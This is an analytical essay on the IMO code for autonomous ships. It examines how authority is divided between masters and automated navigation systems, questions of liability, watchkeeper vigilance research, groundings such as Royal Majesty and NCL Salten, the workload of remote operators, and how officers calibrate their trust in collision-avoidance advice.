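In the crossing encounter described earlier, the 40-degree turn takes the northbound ship away from its planned line at nearly 10 knots. If the plan allows half a mile either side, the ship crosses that limit in about three minutes. It is two miles off its line when the vessels are closest. The master must approve the manoeuvre if it counts as a modification of the plan, but only receives an alert if it counts as a deviation. The more natural reading is that a temporary detour is a deviation and a new route is a modification. But IMO doesn't define the boundary between them, and a detour that didn't rejoin the old track for another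 fifty miles would be hard to classify.

| Decision | What the Code requires of a person |
|---|---|
| Adopting or modifying the voyage plan | The master approves it and verifies that it is correct |
| Steering within the allowed deviation | Supervision, with the ability to override |
| Altering course or speed to avoid a collision or grounding | Supervision, verification "as appropriate", and the ability to override |
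| Deviating from the voyage plan when circumstances require it | The master receives an alert |

On this reading of the text, the master decides the ship's destination and route, while the system may decide every turn to avoid traffic. IMO has not said this explicitly, and section 8.7 gives some support to a stricter reading. Its requirement that the crew be able to verify the system's decisions could mean that they must check each turn before the ship makes it. But the words "as appropriate" weaken the requirement, and a person can also verify a turn after the ship has begun it.

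The Code therefore seems to allow a system to act only with the officer's approval, to act unless the officer vetoes it, or to act first and inform the officer afterwards. The owner or builder proposes one of these arrangements in the documents that set out how the ship will operate and which tasks are assigned to people, and the administration approves those documents. Who makes the minute-to-minute decisions is therefore largely settled ashore, before the voyage. The master can override the system at sea, but may be unable to make it wait for approval before it acts.

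Practical reasons support treating routes and turns differently. A master can check a route at leisure before departure, and an undetected shoal on it would endanger the ship however well the system avoided traffic. Waiting for approval of an avoidance turn, by contrast, reduces the distance at which the ships pass. But COLREG leaves the most to judgement in avoidance, and the master's approval of the voyage plan does not affect how the system will make those judgements.

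### Oversight of an autonomous system

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that the Code seems to contradict itself. It defines autonomous equipment by its ability to work without human intervention, but also requires human oversight and control. She doubts that a completely autonomous function could exist in practice under such rules. She also cites the requirement for a minimum number of qualified personnel, which she takes to mean people on board. She worked from an advanced draft because the adopted text was not yet public.

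The objection fails as a point of logic. The adopted definition requires equipment to work without human intervention only "under specified conditions". This description of the equipment's capability is compatible with section 8.7, which covers what people must be able to do, just as a lift can run without an attendant and still have a stop button. The adopted provisions on manning also allow remote operators to fill some or all of the required posts, so they don't require people to be on board.

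It is stronger as a practical objection. If people must "always be able and prepared" to take over without risk to the outcome, either somebody must follow the traffic throughout or the system must give enough warning for somebody to catch up. The first option may make the ship safer, but it leaves the officer with almost as much work as before. The second works only for problems the system recognizes, so there would be no warning about a fishing boat it had failed to detect. The Code does not settle whether the owner's wish for fewer watchkeepers or the regulator's wish for constant readiness takes priority. It acknowledges only that operating without any human interaction "has limitations".

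Friedman also finds it unclear whether a remote operations centre could itself be autonomous, with systems on the ship and ashore communicating without people. The adopted Code defines a remote operator as a qualified person, which answers part of her question. But the supervising agent may be software, so one program could supervise another, provided that a human master remained responsible and people could still take over.

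### Responsibility without the means to exercise it

The Code names a master, which closes the responsibility gap that most people worry about with autonomous ships, in which nobody answers for what the machine does. But the named master may lack the information, time, authority or means of intervention that the role requires. Leite Neves da Luz calls this a capability gap and considers it the more serious danger.

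He examines the master's position from four angles. The master needs understandable information about the situation and the basis for the system's decisions, but not a reconstruction of every computational step. The master also needs time to act on that information. The lines of authority between the master, crew, remote operators and company must be clear. After an accident, investigators must be able to reconstruct what happened and determine whether intervention was realistically possible.

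The Code has provisions on all four points, but they vary in precision. Systems must keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. The Code requires "ample" time but gives no figure, so one administration could interpret it as thirty seconds and another as ten minutes, and a breach would be hard to prove. It also requires clear lines of authority but leaves each company to define them.

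An administration has a chance to find a capability gap before it certifies a ship. The IMO approval process requires a summary of the tasks that people and machines will perform in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The summary should make it possible to evaluate the operators' expected workload and how the system supports their thinking. A careful administration could reject a design that left one master watching five ships in crowded waters. But the approval depends on a workload forecast, and actual traffic may be heavier than expected.

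The master's responsibility also does not depend on being able to intervene. Under Section 8.7, the master should have the means to intervene, but Section 14.2.1.10 makes the master responsible for safe operation "at all times", with no exception for a frozen display or a warning that comes too late. The master remains responsible under the Code even if a shipowner or manufacturer has failed in its own duties. The Code therefore allows the gap that Leite Neves da Luz describes, although its text doesn't show how often masters will face it in practice.

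According to IMO's report on the session, the Cook Islands was concerned that the draft Code gave too little consideration to the human element. Saudi Arabia had proposed including provisions on how people and automation interact, but the committee put this off until the trial period that will follow the Code's adoption.

### Responsibility and liability

The Code uses "responsible" in more than one sense. Calling an agent "responsible" for control actions means only that somebody has assigned it the task. The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation, a duty that software can't hold. Neither statement establishes who pays for the damage after a collision or whom a court may punish.

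The law firm Hill Dickinson notes in *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* that the Code leaves liability to other maritime regimes. In most maritime countries, liability for a collision depends on fault, and the shipowner normally answers for the negligence of the master and crew. For oil spills from tankers, an international convention makes the registered owner liable without proof of fault and largely shields the crew from victims' claims. A master may still lose a licence or face prosecution.

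During the negotiations, one state wanted the preamble to emphasize liability, including possible strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy. The adopted preamble doesn't mention it. Strict liability would let the owner of a damaged yacht recover the cost without proving that the master could have prevented the collision. It would not stop an authority from taking separate action against the master.

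Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that the human operator nearest to a highly automated system may take the blame for its actions despite having had little control over them, which protects the technology's reputation. She calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

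Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it had closed because of an indicator light that showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. She also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. People made serious errors in both cases, but Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those errors and gave less attention to the design that had left people confused at the critical moment.

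A ship's master could be in the same position. Suppose a system turns the ship towards an undetected fishing boat, and the officer sees the boat forty seconds before impact. An inquiry could truthfully report that the master was responsible, that the override worked and that nobody pressed it in time. It might then conclude that the people on the bridge had failed, without asking whether forty seconds was enough. The logs that the Code requires could help the officer by showing when the boat first appeared on a display, or hurt the officer by showing that an alarm went unanswered. IMO provides for administrations and accident investigators to receive the logs on request, but does not mention access for the master.

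The Code also guards against putting all the blame on the bridge. Entities that develop, deploy or operate software must have mechanisms for accountability, and the software must be auditable and traceable to them. This lets an investigator trace a programming error to its source, but it does not make the developer liable.

Elish draws on a close reading of a few accidents, which can show how blame can shift but not how often it does. At sea, owners and insurers usually bear the financial cost, so the metaphor fits prosecutions and the loss of licences or reputations better than it fits damages. There is also a case for making one person answerable, because a master who expects to be blamed has a strong reason to reject an unsafe arrangement, and has the authority to refuse to sail with it. But this protects the ship only if the master knows the system's weaknesses and can refuse without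 losing the job.

### Crewed ships outside the Code

If an administration does not apply the Code to a fully crewed ship, switching on a system that avoids traffic does not change the officer's legal duties. The STCW standards still make the officer of the watch primarily responsible for safe navigation, and COLREG still requires a proper lookout. Rule 2 of COLREG does not excuse the vessel or its owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglecting to comply with the rules, and it does not mention the company that wrote the software.

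SOLAS regulation V/24 already governs automatic steering. In heavy traffic, restricted visibility or other hazardous situations, the crew must be able to take manual control of the steering immediately, and a qualified helmsman must be available without delay and ready to take over. A responsible officer must make or supervise any change between automatic and manual steering, and the crew must test manual steering after prolonged use of the automatic system. Governments agreed these rules for heading and track control. Applying them to a system that also avoids other ships would treat it as a more capable autopilot, and the officer would still decide whether it is safe to use.

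The older rules are specific about the officer's duties but have few requirements for software that decides how to avoid another ship. For example, they do not require the software to log its decisions in enough detail to reconstruct them. The Code does, but it may not apply to the ship. Crossley advises answering "Not applicable" to questions about such a ship's degree of autonomy. This is sensible for classification, but it does not settle whether the ship's automatic system is good enough for the way its officers use it.

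A flag state's administration can permit departures from the normal arrangements. Under SOLAS, it may accept different equipment or arrangements if it is satisfied that they are at least as effective as those prescribed. The STCW Convention allows trials of automated or integrated systems for a limited period if they are at least as safe as the normal arrangements. In 2019, IMO approved interim guidelines for trials of autonomous ships. A flag state could use these options to test an unattended bridge, but an owner can't lawfully leave the bridge empty just because a manufacturer considers its system reliable.

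The flag state's permission may also not be enough in another country's waters. When IMO adopted the Code, it urged governments to facilitate the safe operation of these ships if they are satisfied that a ship complies with the Code and any additional measures needed in their jurisdictions. During the discussion, one state reiterated its right to regulate the ships' entry into its waters.

Classification societies supply much of the technical detail. They set standards for ships' structure and equipment, inspect ships against them, and often carry out statutory surveys for flag states. DNV, based in Norway, published a guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships in 2018 and has since introduced class notations for them. The notations treat navigation separately from functions such as engineering, and distinguish decision support from supervised and full autonomy. They can therefore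 record a difference that IMO's Degree 1 does not show. But a notation is a technical judgement about the ship and its systems, and cannot relieve an officer of a watch that the law requires.

### The timetable to a mandatory code

IMO plans to make the Code mandatory once it has experience with the present version. Work on the mandatory version is due in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. The mandatory version would probably become binding through a new chapter of SOLAS.

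These dates have already slipped once. DNV reported in 2022 that the committee was aiming for a mandatory code as early as 1 January 2028. At the May 2026 session, several delegations called the new timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 adoption target, which IMO may revisit if necessary.

The period before then is meant to be an "experience-building phase", in which governments and industry report how the Code works in practice. In May the committee agreed to establish this phase, but the working group ran out of time to discuss how to run it. That discussion moves to the next session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists for 14 to 18 December 2026. Under a draft instruction, the working group's tasks would include designing a reporting template and specifying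 what data to collect.

The choice of data will affect what IMO can learn about authority. Leite Neves da Luz argues that a count of voyages without casualties would reveal less than near misses and failed attempts to intervene. A successful voyage may not show whether the master could have taken over, because the master may never have needed to. He recommends testing transfers of command between remote centres and overrides under time pressure.

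IMO's Legal Committee handles liability separately, under its own road map for autonomous ships. It revised the road map in 2025 to follow changes in the safety committee's plans, according to IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)* (2025), and it agreed a further revision before the May 2026 session.

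## What monitoring does to the person who monitors

Under the MASS Code, the people who supervise an automated function must always be able and prepared to take it over. On a quiet watch, an officer has to stay ready for hours while the system does everything right, which people find hard. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, prompted by the difficulties of wartime radar operators, tested how long people could keep noticing rare signals. His subjects began to miss more of them within about half an hour.

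### How attention fades

An officer on the open ocean may see no other ship for hours, and a good system will deal correctly with each one that appears. Every look at the radar then confirms what the officer already believed, so looking comes to seem unnecessary. The officer checks the radar less often and less thoroughly, perhaps making sure only that no alarm is showing instead of working out where each vessel is going.

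The interval between looks limits how soon the officer can notice a mistake. If a problem begins at a random moment, an officer who checks the traffic every three minutes will see it after a minute and a half on average, and one who checks every twelve minutes will see it after six. In the crossing encounter described earlier, a delay of six minutes would reduce the passing distance from about two miles to a mile and a quarter, and a delay of twelve would leave little more than half a mile. The delay would be longer if the officer didn't understand the situation at first glance.

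Situational awareness depends partly on what the officer has already seen. An officer who has just steered through a fishing fleet knows which boat turned without warning and which one is trailing nets. If the system did the steering, the officer may have had the same boats on the screen without thinking about any of them, and would then have to work out what they are doing from scratch when something goes wrong.

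If the system detects a problem and sounds an alarm, the officer loses only the time needed to understand the situation. If it fails to detect a boat, the only safeguard is an officer who may have stopped looking closely because the system is usually right.

Psychologists disagree about the cause of the decline. *The Role of the Prefrontal Cortex and Functional Connectivity during Maritime Operations* (Fan, Blanco‐Davis et al., 2020) describes two explanations. One is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, so attention worsens the longer the task lasts. The other is that monotonous work leads people to disengage and think about something else. Rest should help if the resource is exhausted, while a more interesting task should help if the mind has wandered. Sleepiness is a separate problem, because a well-rested officer can still lose track of the traffic and an exhausted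 one can fall asleep even in a busy channel.

### Experiments in ship simulators

Fan and colleagues put 40 people, half of them experienced seafarers and half trainees or ratings, on a simulated bridge. Each watched an empty sea for just under 20 minutes on average until another ship came over the horizon on a collision course. They pressed a button when they saw it, then decided when to turn. Sensors on the forehead measured blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in attention and planning. Activity on its right side fell during the watch and rose once participants had a decision to make. Measures of how parts of this region worked together were also associated with how well participants spotted and avoided the ship.

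*Behind the eyes of a watchkeeping officer* (Bury, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment in which 60 seafarers kept watch for 30 minutes for a single vessel that gave a poor radar echo. Half of them also had to report their ship's position every three minutes, which the researchers expected to distract them. Brain activity again declined, but less among those who made reports. The researchers found no evidence that reporting made people worse at spotting the vessel.

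Bury and colleagues conclude that watchkeepers need something to do, but their measurements support a narrower claim. Greater prefrontal activity may reflect the effort of making reports, and the measurements do not show that the reporting group saw the vessel sooner. The two experiments also share authors and a method, so the second is only partly independent of the first. The participants were looking out for ships themselves, whereas an officer supervising a collision-avoidance system has to watch the traffic and also judge the system's assessment of it.

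A simulator study in Norway came closer to that task. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 people, some navigators and the others video gamers, supervise simulated autonomous vessels from a remote workstation. They watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes, supervised one vessel or three, had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event, and worked with or without a decision support system. Each participant faced two events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice the problem and take over.

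Participants who watched for longer were more bored, but this had only minor effects on their performance. They performed worse when they supervised three vessels, had less time or lacked decision support. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall.

This is weak support for the idea that half an hour of monitoring by itself ruins a person's ability to step in. But 30 minutes is an eighth of an ordinary four-hour watch, and the participants knew they were in an experiment in which something would probably happen. The first event had also put them on their guard before the second. An officer who has watched a system work perfectly for six months is in a different position. The sample also limits what the study can detect. Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, so a complete design would have had one person in each. That is enough to compare 16 people with 16 others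 on a single factor, but not to learn much about how the factors combine.

Combinations of factors may matter most. In a 2023 preprint of the study, Veitch and colleagues reported that monitoring time did affect performance when combined with time pressure, and that gamers had an advantage in some conditions. Neither result appears in the abstract of the published article, so it would be unwise to rely on them. The first is plausible, though, because a bored operator who starts slowly can recover with a minute to spare but may not with only 20 seconds.

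### Whether it matters who chooses the action

Many more experiments exist outside shipping, and their overall message is in dispute. Some researchers believe that the more an automated system does, the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Its best-known support is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, published in 2014, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, have since defended. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

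Few of the experiments had published effect sizes, so the meta-analysis compared rankings. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated and checked whether performance followed the same order. The correlation is +1 if the two orders match and −1 if they are opposite. Across the experiments, it was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked and −0.34 for performance after it failed and people had to do the task by hand. For situational awareness, it was −0.29.

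The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared systems supplying or analysing information with systems that also selected an action. The figures there were +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers think that having to choose an action makes people work out what is going on, and that they understand the situation less well once a machine chooses for them.

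A ship can cross this boundary without being autonomous. A system that warns of a collision only analyses information, but once it recommends a manoeuvre, it is selecting an action. If the meta-analysis is right, an officer who keeps accepting recommended turns could lose some of the same understanding as an officer whose ship turns by itself, even though each turn needs approval.

The evidence is limited. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, and the very strong figure comes from six at most. Fourteen of the 18 used students as participants. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the idea with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station. The crews followed realistic procedures with different amounts of computer help. Their situational awareness rose as automation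 increased, and the researchers found neither the expected change in workload nor worse performance in failures. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued earlier that simple and complex systems differ in kind. If so, results from simple laboratory tasks would be a poor guide to a control room or a ship's bridge.

In the same issue of the journal, Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. A valve in the power station failed to close, but the computer system that helped the crews kept working, and more help from a working system would not be expected to do harm. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which recorded whether operators knew which readings were important but not whether they knew what the readings were. On a bridge, an officer could know that the distance to a crossing ship matters without knowing that it is now two miles. There were only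 eight crews in each condition, so the experiment could have missed a real effect, and the crews' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop.

Wickens and colleagues are defending their own theory, but their first objection is a good one and the most important for ships. Masters worry about a collision-avoidance system that misses a boat, and the nuclear experiment included nothing equivalent. Its result is still a reason not to assume that trained officers will behave like students doing a laboratory task. Wickens and colleagues themselves accept that the evidence from complex work is ambiguous.

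### Royal Majesty, 1995

The passenger ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on the evening of 10 June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the ship was about 17 miles from where its watch officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

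About 52 minutes after departure, the cable between the satellite positioning receiver and its antenna separated at a connection. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its course and speed alone. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change. It continued to steer by the estimated positions and, as the NTSB explains, no longer corrected for wind, current or sea. An east-northeasterly wind and sea then pushed the ship slowly to the west-southwest.

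The ship sailed like this for more than 30 hours, drifting off its track by about half a mile an hour on average. Nothing changed suddenly enough to draw attention. Checking the satellite receiver would not have helped, because it was the source of the error. The officers needed an independent position, which they could have taken from the ship's receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system that used transmitters on land. According to the NTSB, the ship's integrated navigation system could have detected the large discrepancy as the ship neared Nantucket if it had been able to compare the two positions. It couldn't, so the officers had to make the comparison themselves.

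People on the bridge did notice that something was wrong. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, the port lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, a sign of shallows. The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing. Soon afterwards the ship lurched and heeled over on the shoal.

Experiments on vigilance usually measure whether a watcher notices a signal. On Royal Majesty, a lookout noticed one and told the officer in charge, who did not act on it. The accident was a problem of trust as much as of alertness. The officers trusted the position their equipment gave, although the equipment was no longer measuring it, and treated what could be seen outside as less reliable. The NTSB found that they had relied too much on the bridge's automated features.

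According to the NTSB, the ship ended up on the wrong track because the officers failed to monitor properly. The NTSB also listed inadequate international standards as contributing factors, both for training officers on such bridges and for designing, installing and testing the equipment. It did not cite sleep as a cause. The bridge was not short of people, since the officer had at least one lookout and the master visited during the evening.

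The ship's depth alarm might have prevented the grounding. It was meant to sound when the water under the keel became too shallow, but nobody had reset it from zero to three metres on leaving Bermuda. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* points out that the alarm would otherwise have sounded over two other shoals before the ship reached the one where it grounded.

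### NCL Salten, 2025

The container ship NCL Salten ran aground in the Trondheim Fjord in Norway shortly before six in the morning on 22 May 2025. Its bow stopped a few metres from a house, according to AP's *On-duty navigator was allegedly asleep when cargo ship ran aground in Norway*. None of the 16 people on board was injured. The 135-metre ship had been travelling at about 16 knots, Schuler (2025) reported in *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home*. The second officer was alone on watch and admitted falling asleep. Prosecutors charged him with negligent navigation.

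Ships of this size must carry a bridge navigational watch alarm, which requires the watchkeeper to show at set intervals that they are still active, usually by pressing a button or moving. If the watchkeeper doesn't respond, the alarm sounds on the bridge and then wakes the master or another officer. The second officer said he had heard no alarm. After salvage crews refloated the ship, inspectors confirmed that the watch alarm had been off before the grounding, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025).

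This accident is poor evidence about how well people monitor, because the officer was asleep and wasn't monitoring at all. A dull watch, a short night or the early hour may have made it easier for him to fall asleep, but neither the inspection nor his admission shows which of these mattered.

We can learn much more from the accident about manning and alarms. The watchkeeper was alone on the bridge, so nobody could wake him or notice that the ship was heading for the shore. At that latitude in late May the sun is up well before six, so the rule allowing a sole lookout by day could apply, but a fjord leaves less room for error than the open sea. A watch alarm is meant to prevent this kind of accident, but somebody had switched it off or left it off. DailyMare's *NCL Salten grounds again in Norway* notes that the ship had also grounded in 2023 and 2024, which raises questions about how it was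 run but does not show that the causes were the same.

A watch alarm would probably have saved NCL Salten if it had sounded early enough. It would not have helped Royal Majesty, because the officers were awake and could have pressed the button every few minutes until the ship reached the shoal.

### The British investigators' statement

The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) has drawn a broader conclusion from recent accidents. In the *MAIB Annual Report* for 2024 (MAIB, 2025), the Chief Inspector saw a need to "radically rethink the role of human watchkeepers in the digital age". The Chief Inspector wrote that "humans do not make good monitors" and that people with too little to occupy them will find other things to do. Watchkeepers can also be reluctant to use functions that would alert them to a problem, according to the report, which cites a study of electronic charts that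 MAIB conducted with Danish investigators.

The statement followed several serious collisions involving merchant ships in 2024, some still under investigation at the time, according to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025). MAIB said it would further examine the use of alert functions in future investigations. MAIB was therefore judging a pattern from experience and had not yet measured how often poor monitoring causes accidents. Investigators' files, like the 80 percent figure for human error, also leave out the accidents that watchkeepers prevented.

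An alarm added to make up for human inattention still depends on people to keep it switched on and properly set. When Royal Majesty grounded, nobody had set the depth alarm to a useful value, and when NCL Salten grounded, the watch alarm was off. Officers may have reasons for leaving an alarm off or poorly set, especially if it often sounds for nothing.

### One operator with several ships

A remote operations centre may reduce boredom, because an operator with several ships is less likely to have nothing to do. But two ships can then need attention at once. Man and Persson, who study remote centres for electric car ferries, expect operators to move from direct control to supervision, possibly of several vessels, as in the Horten centre's trial with three ships.

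As a simplified case, suppose one operator has six ships, each of which calls for help at random, once every two hours on average, and each call takes ten minutes. That makes three calls an hour, which take up 30 minutes of the operator's time. Because the calls come at random, half of them have to wait while the operator deals with an earlier one.

With *n* ships, the busy share is *b* = *n*/12. If every call takes exactly ten minutes, the average wait, including calls answered immediately, is 10*b*/(2(1 − *b*)) minutes.

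| Ships | Share of time the operator is busy | Share of calls that must wait | Average wait over all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% | Under 2 minutes |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 100% | Practically all | Grows without limit |

These figures are invented, and the model ignores that a ship already waiting for help is unlikely to call again. Its most useful lesson is that waiting grows much faster than the number of ships. Going from six ships to nine increases the fleet by half but triples the average wait. An owner who looked only at the share of time the operator is busy might think that an operator with six ships had plenty of spare capacity.

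Whether a wait is dangerous depends on the call. Five minutes may not matter if the call is to approve a new route. But if the operator has 60 seconds to act, the longer of the two limits in the Veitch experiment, help would come too late for nearly half of all calls from the six ships. A second operator could take the waiting calls, or the ships could be equipped to stop safely by themselves, but the owner would have to pay extra for either.

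Calls at sea are also unlikely to be independent of one another. Fog in a busy strait can cause trouble for every ship there within the same few minutes, and a failed communications link can affect a whole fleet. Even if the average load over a month is low, the operator could face four calls at once on the worst night of the year. An administration checking an owner's workload forecast would need to look at the worst nights in particular.

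The calculation covers only the ships that ask for help. In this example, the operator spends half the time dealing with one ship, and nobody watches the other five during that time. If one of them has missed a fishing boat, it will not call, and the operator is even less likely to notice than a bored officer with only one ship. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, distinguish an operator who assesses incoming information and decides whether to step in from one who waits for the system to ask. An owner who assigns six ships to one person may intend the first kind of supervision but get the second whenever the operator is busy.

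Experiments with real vessels are still small. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five experts imagined being a captain ashore responsible for ten ferries, and took control of a single research vessel in a Norwegian harbour. The paper presents this as an early study to guide the design, with interviews about awareness, workload and trust. Such a study can reveal a confusing display, but it can't establish that anyone could look after ten ferries. The Veitch experiment provides better evidence, though from a simulator. Performance dropped with three vessels, half the number in the example above.

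### What might help

Giving the watchkeeper a useful task is the remedy with the most direct maritime evidence, although that evidence is about brain activity. Bury and colleagues recommend following a set search pattern across the bridge equipment and the view outside, and their university now teaches two such patterns to trainee officers. They don't recommend chart corrections or other paperwork, which would take the officer's mind off the traffic. According to Nautilus Federation's *Maritime malaise*, one airline pilot described treating the autopilot like a bad co-pilot and watching everything the aircraft did. Most of the pilots said that chatting to a colleague worked best, which an officer alone on the bridge can't do.

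A search pattern would also have to include the right checks. On Royal Majesty, an officer could have inspected the satellite position every few minutes without discovering anything. Regularly comparing it with the Loran-C position or the water depth would have exposed the error and given the officer a real task. On a ship with a collision-avoidance system, the equivalent might be to pick out the next vessel by eye, decide what to do about it, and only then look at the system's proposal. This keeps the officer choosing actions, which the meta-analysis suggests is what matters, but the maritime experiments did not test this routine.

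Owners could also leave part of the work to the officer, for instance by having people steer during some periods of moderate traffic. That would give up some of the fuel savings and consistency that owners buy these systems for. It would also bring back ordinary human mistakes, so it is worth doing only if the officer's better readiness prevents more harm than the extra manual work causes.

Attention falls within half an hour, which is a reason to shorten watches, but no ship could change its watch that often without many more officers, and information can get lost at each change. Shorter watches may also make fatigue worse. When three officers share the day, cutting each watch from four hours to two reduces their time off between watches from eight hours to four, which is too little for a full night's sleep. Where two people are on the bridge, swapping tasks every half-hour would relieve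 the monotony without breaking up anyone's sleep. The simulator studies don't compare watches of different lengths, so the benefit of either change is a guess.

Alertness alarms have a narrower purpose, and the case for them is clearer. The small cargo ship Nora Victoria grounded in 2014 because its skipper had fallen asleep. In its *Report on marine accident with Nora Victoria* (2015), the Accident Investigation Board Norway recommended a barrier against sleepiness for cargo ships under 150 gross tons. Larger ships already had to carry a watch alarm, and the Board believed that something similar on smaller ships would help prevent these accidents.

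Even when such an alarm is on, IMO's standard lets it go up to 12 minutes between checks, and a ship at 16 knots covers more than three miles in that time. A shorter interval catches a sleeping officer sooner but interrupts a working one more often, which gives the crew a reason to switch the alarm off. The alarm also detects only a button press or a movement, so an officer can respond to it while looking at a phone.

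Better ways of delivering warnings may help people who are awake but looking elsewhere. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) reports an experiment in which people supervised autonomous ground and aerial vehicles. Cues that participants could feel, with or without visual ones, improved awareness compared with visual cues alone and did not increase workload. The participants rated their own awareness, so the result may partly reflect how informed they felt. A vibrating wristband could draw an officer's attention back to the radar, but only for a hazard that the system had detected.

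## When officers should trust the system, and when they do

Officers' trust in their equipment helped put Royal Majesty aground, but the same trust would have served them well on voyages when the antenna cable was intact. An officer with a collision-avoidance system faces a similar problem at every encounter, because the system is usually right and the officer has to recognize the few occasions when it isn't.

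Much of the research on this problem builds on a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, two human-factors researchers. They treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the system's turns, leaving the steering to it or checking the radar less often. Trust affects reliance but doesn't determine it. An officer who distrusts the system may still use it because the company insists on it or there is no time to work out an alternative.

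Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust, expecting more than the system can deliver, can lead a person to accept bad advice (misuse). Undertrust, expecting too little, can lead a person to reject good advice (disuse). Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight relative to other evidence. It leads people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a danger because no alarm has sounded.

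Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how closely a person's trust follows changes in the system's ability. An officer could trust a system about the right amount on average but too much among fishing boats and too little in open water.

More trust is therefore not always better. According to Maritime Professional, Anschütz strongly emphasized "fostering acceptance" of its automatic collision avoidance system. Acceptance makes a ship safer only in situations the system handles well.

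### Why experience is a poor guide

Ideally, an officer would learn when to trust a system by watching it succeed and fail, but failures at sea are too rare for this to work well. If a system is wrong once in 200 recommendations, about six officers in ten will see no mistake in their first 100. If it is wrong only once in 1,000, nine in ten will see none. An officer who has seen 100 recommendations without a mistake therefore still can't tell which of the two systems is on the bridge.

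The officer may also fail to notice when the system makes a mistake. In a single encounter, a turn of 30 degrees, a turn of 60 degrees and a large reduction in speed may all be safe. If the officer accepts one of them and the ships pass two miles apart, the system may still have misjudged the situation. It may have missed a third vessel that happened to be out of the way, or the other ship may have turned in time and hidden the error. An officer who rejects the advice learns even less, because nobody sees where the recommended manoeuvre would have led.

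Reliability also changes with conditions. Waves and rain produce false echoes on radar, fog obscures camera images, and many small boats don't transmit their position. In its calculations, Wärtsilä's Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM) assumes that other ships will keep their course and speed, as Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) explain in *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*. Its predictions should therefore be better on an ocean crossing than in a busy strait, where ships turn often. An officer who learned to trust it on the crossing might trust it just as much in the strait.

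### An officer's record of objections

Even with complete feedback, an officer could learn the wrong lesson. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the officer rejects 70 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. The officer then makes 35 justified rejections and about 498 unjustified ones, so only about 7 percent of the rejections are justified. The officer also accepts the other 15 wrong recommendations.

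More generally, let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong ones that the officer rejects, and *f* the share of right ones that the officer rejects. The share of rejections that are justified is then *ph*/(*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In this example there are 199 right recommendations for every wrong one, so unjustified rejections can outnumber justified ones even when *f* is low.

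Anybody reviewing the record would find about 14 unnecessary objections for each useful one. The company might ask the officer about the lost time and fuel, or the officer might decide without being asked that objecting is usually a mistake. Suppose the officer then becomes more reluctant to object, and rejects only 30 percent of the wrong recommendations and 1 percent of the right ones.

| | Officer at first | Same officer, now reluctant | Somebody who accepts everything |
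|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| Right recommendations rejected | About 498 | About 100 | 0 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 7% | 13% | No rejections |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Recommendations judged correctly | 94.9% | 98.7% | 99.5% |

The officer appears to have improved, because a larger share of the objections is justified and the share of correct judgements has risen. But more than twice as many errors now get through. If the company assessed officers by their share of correct judgements, an officer who accepted every recommendation without checking it would score highest.

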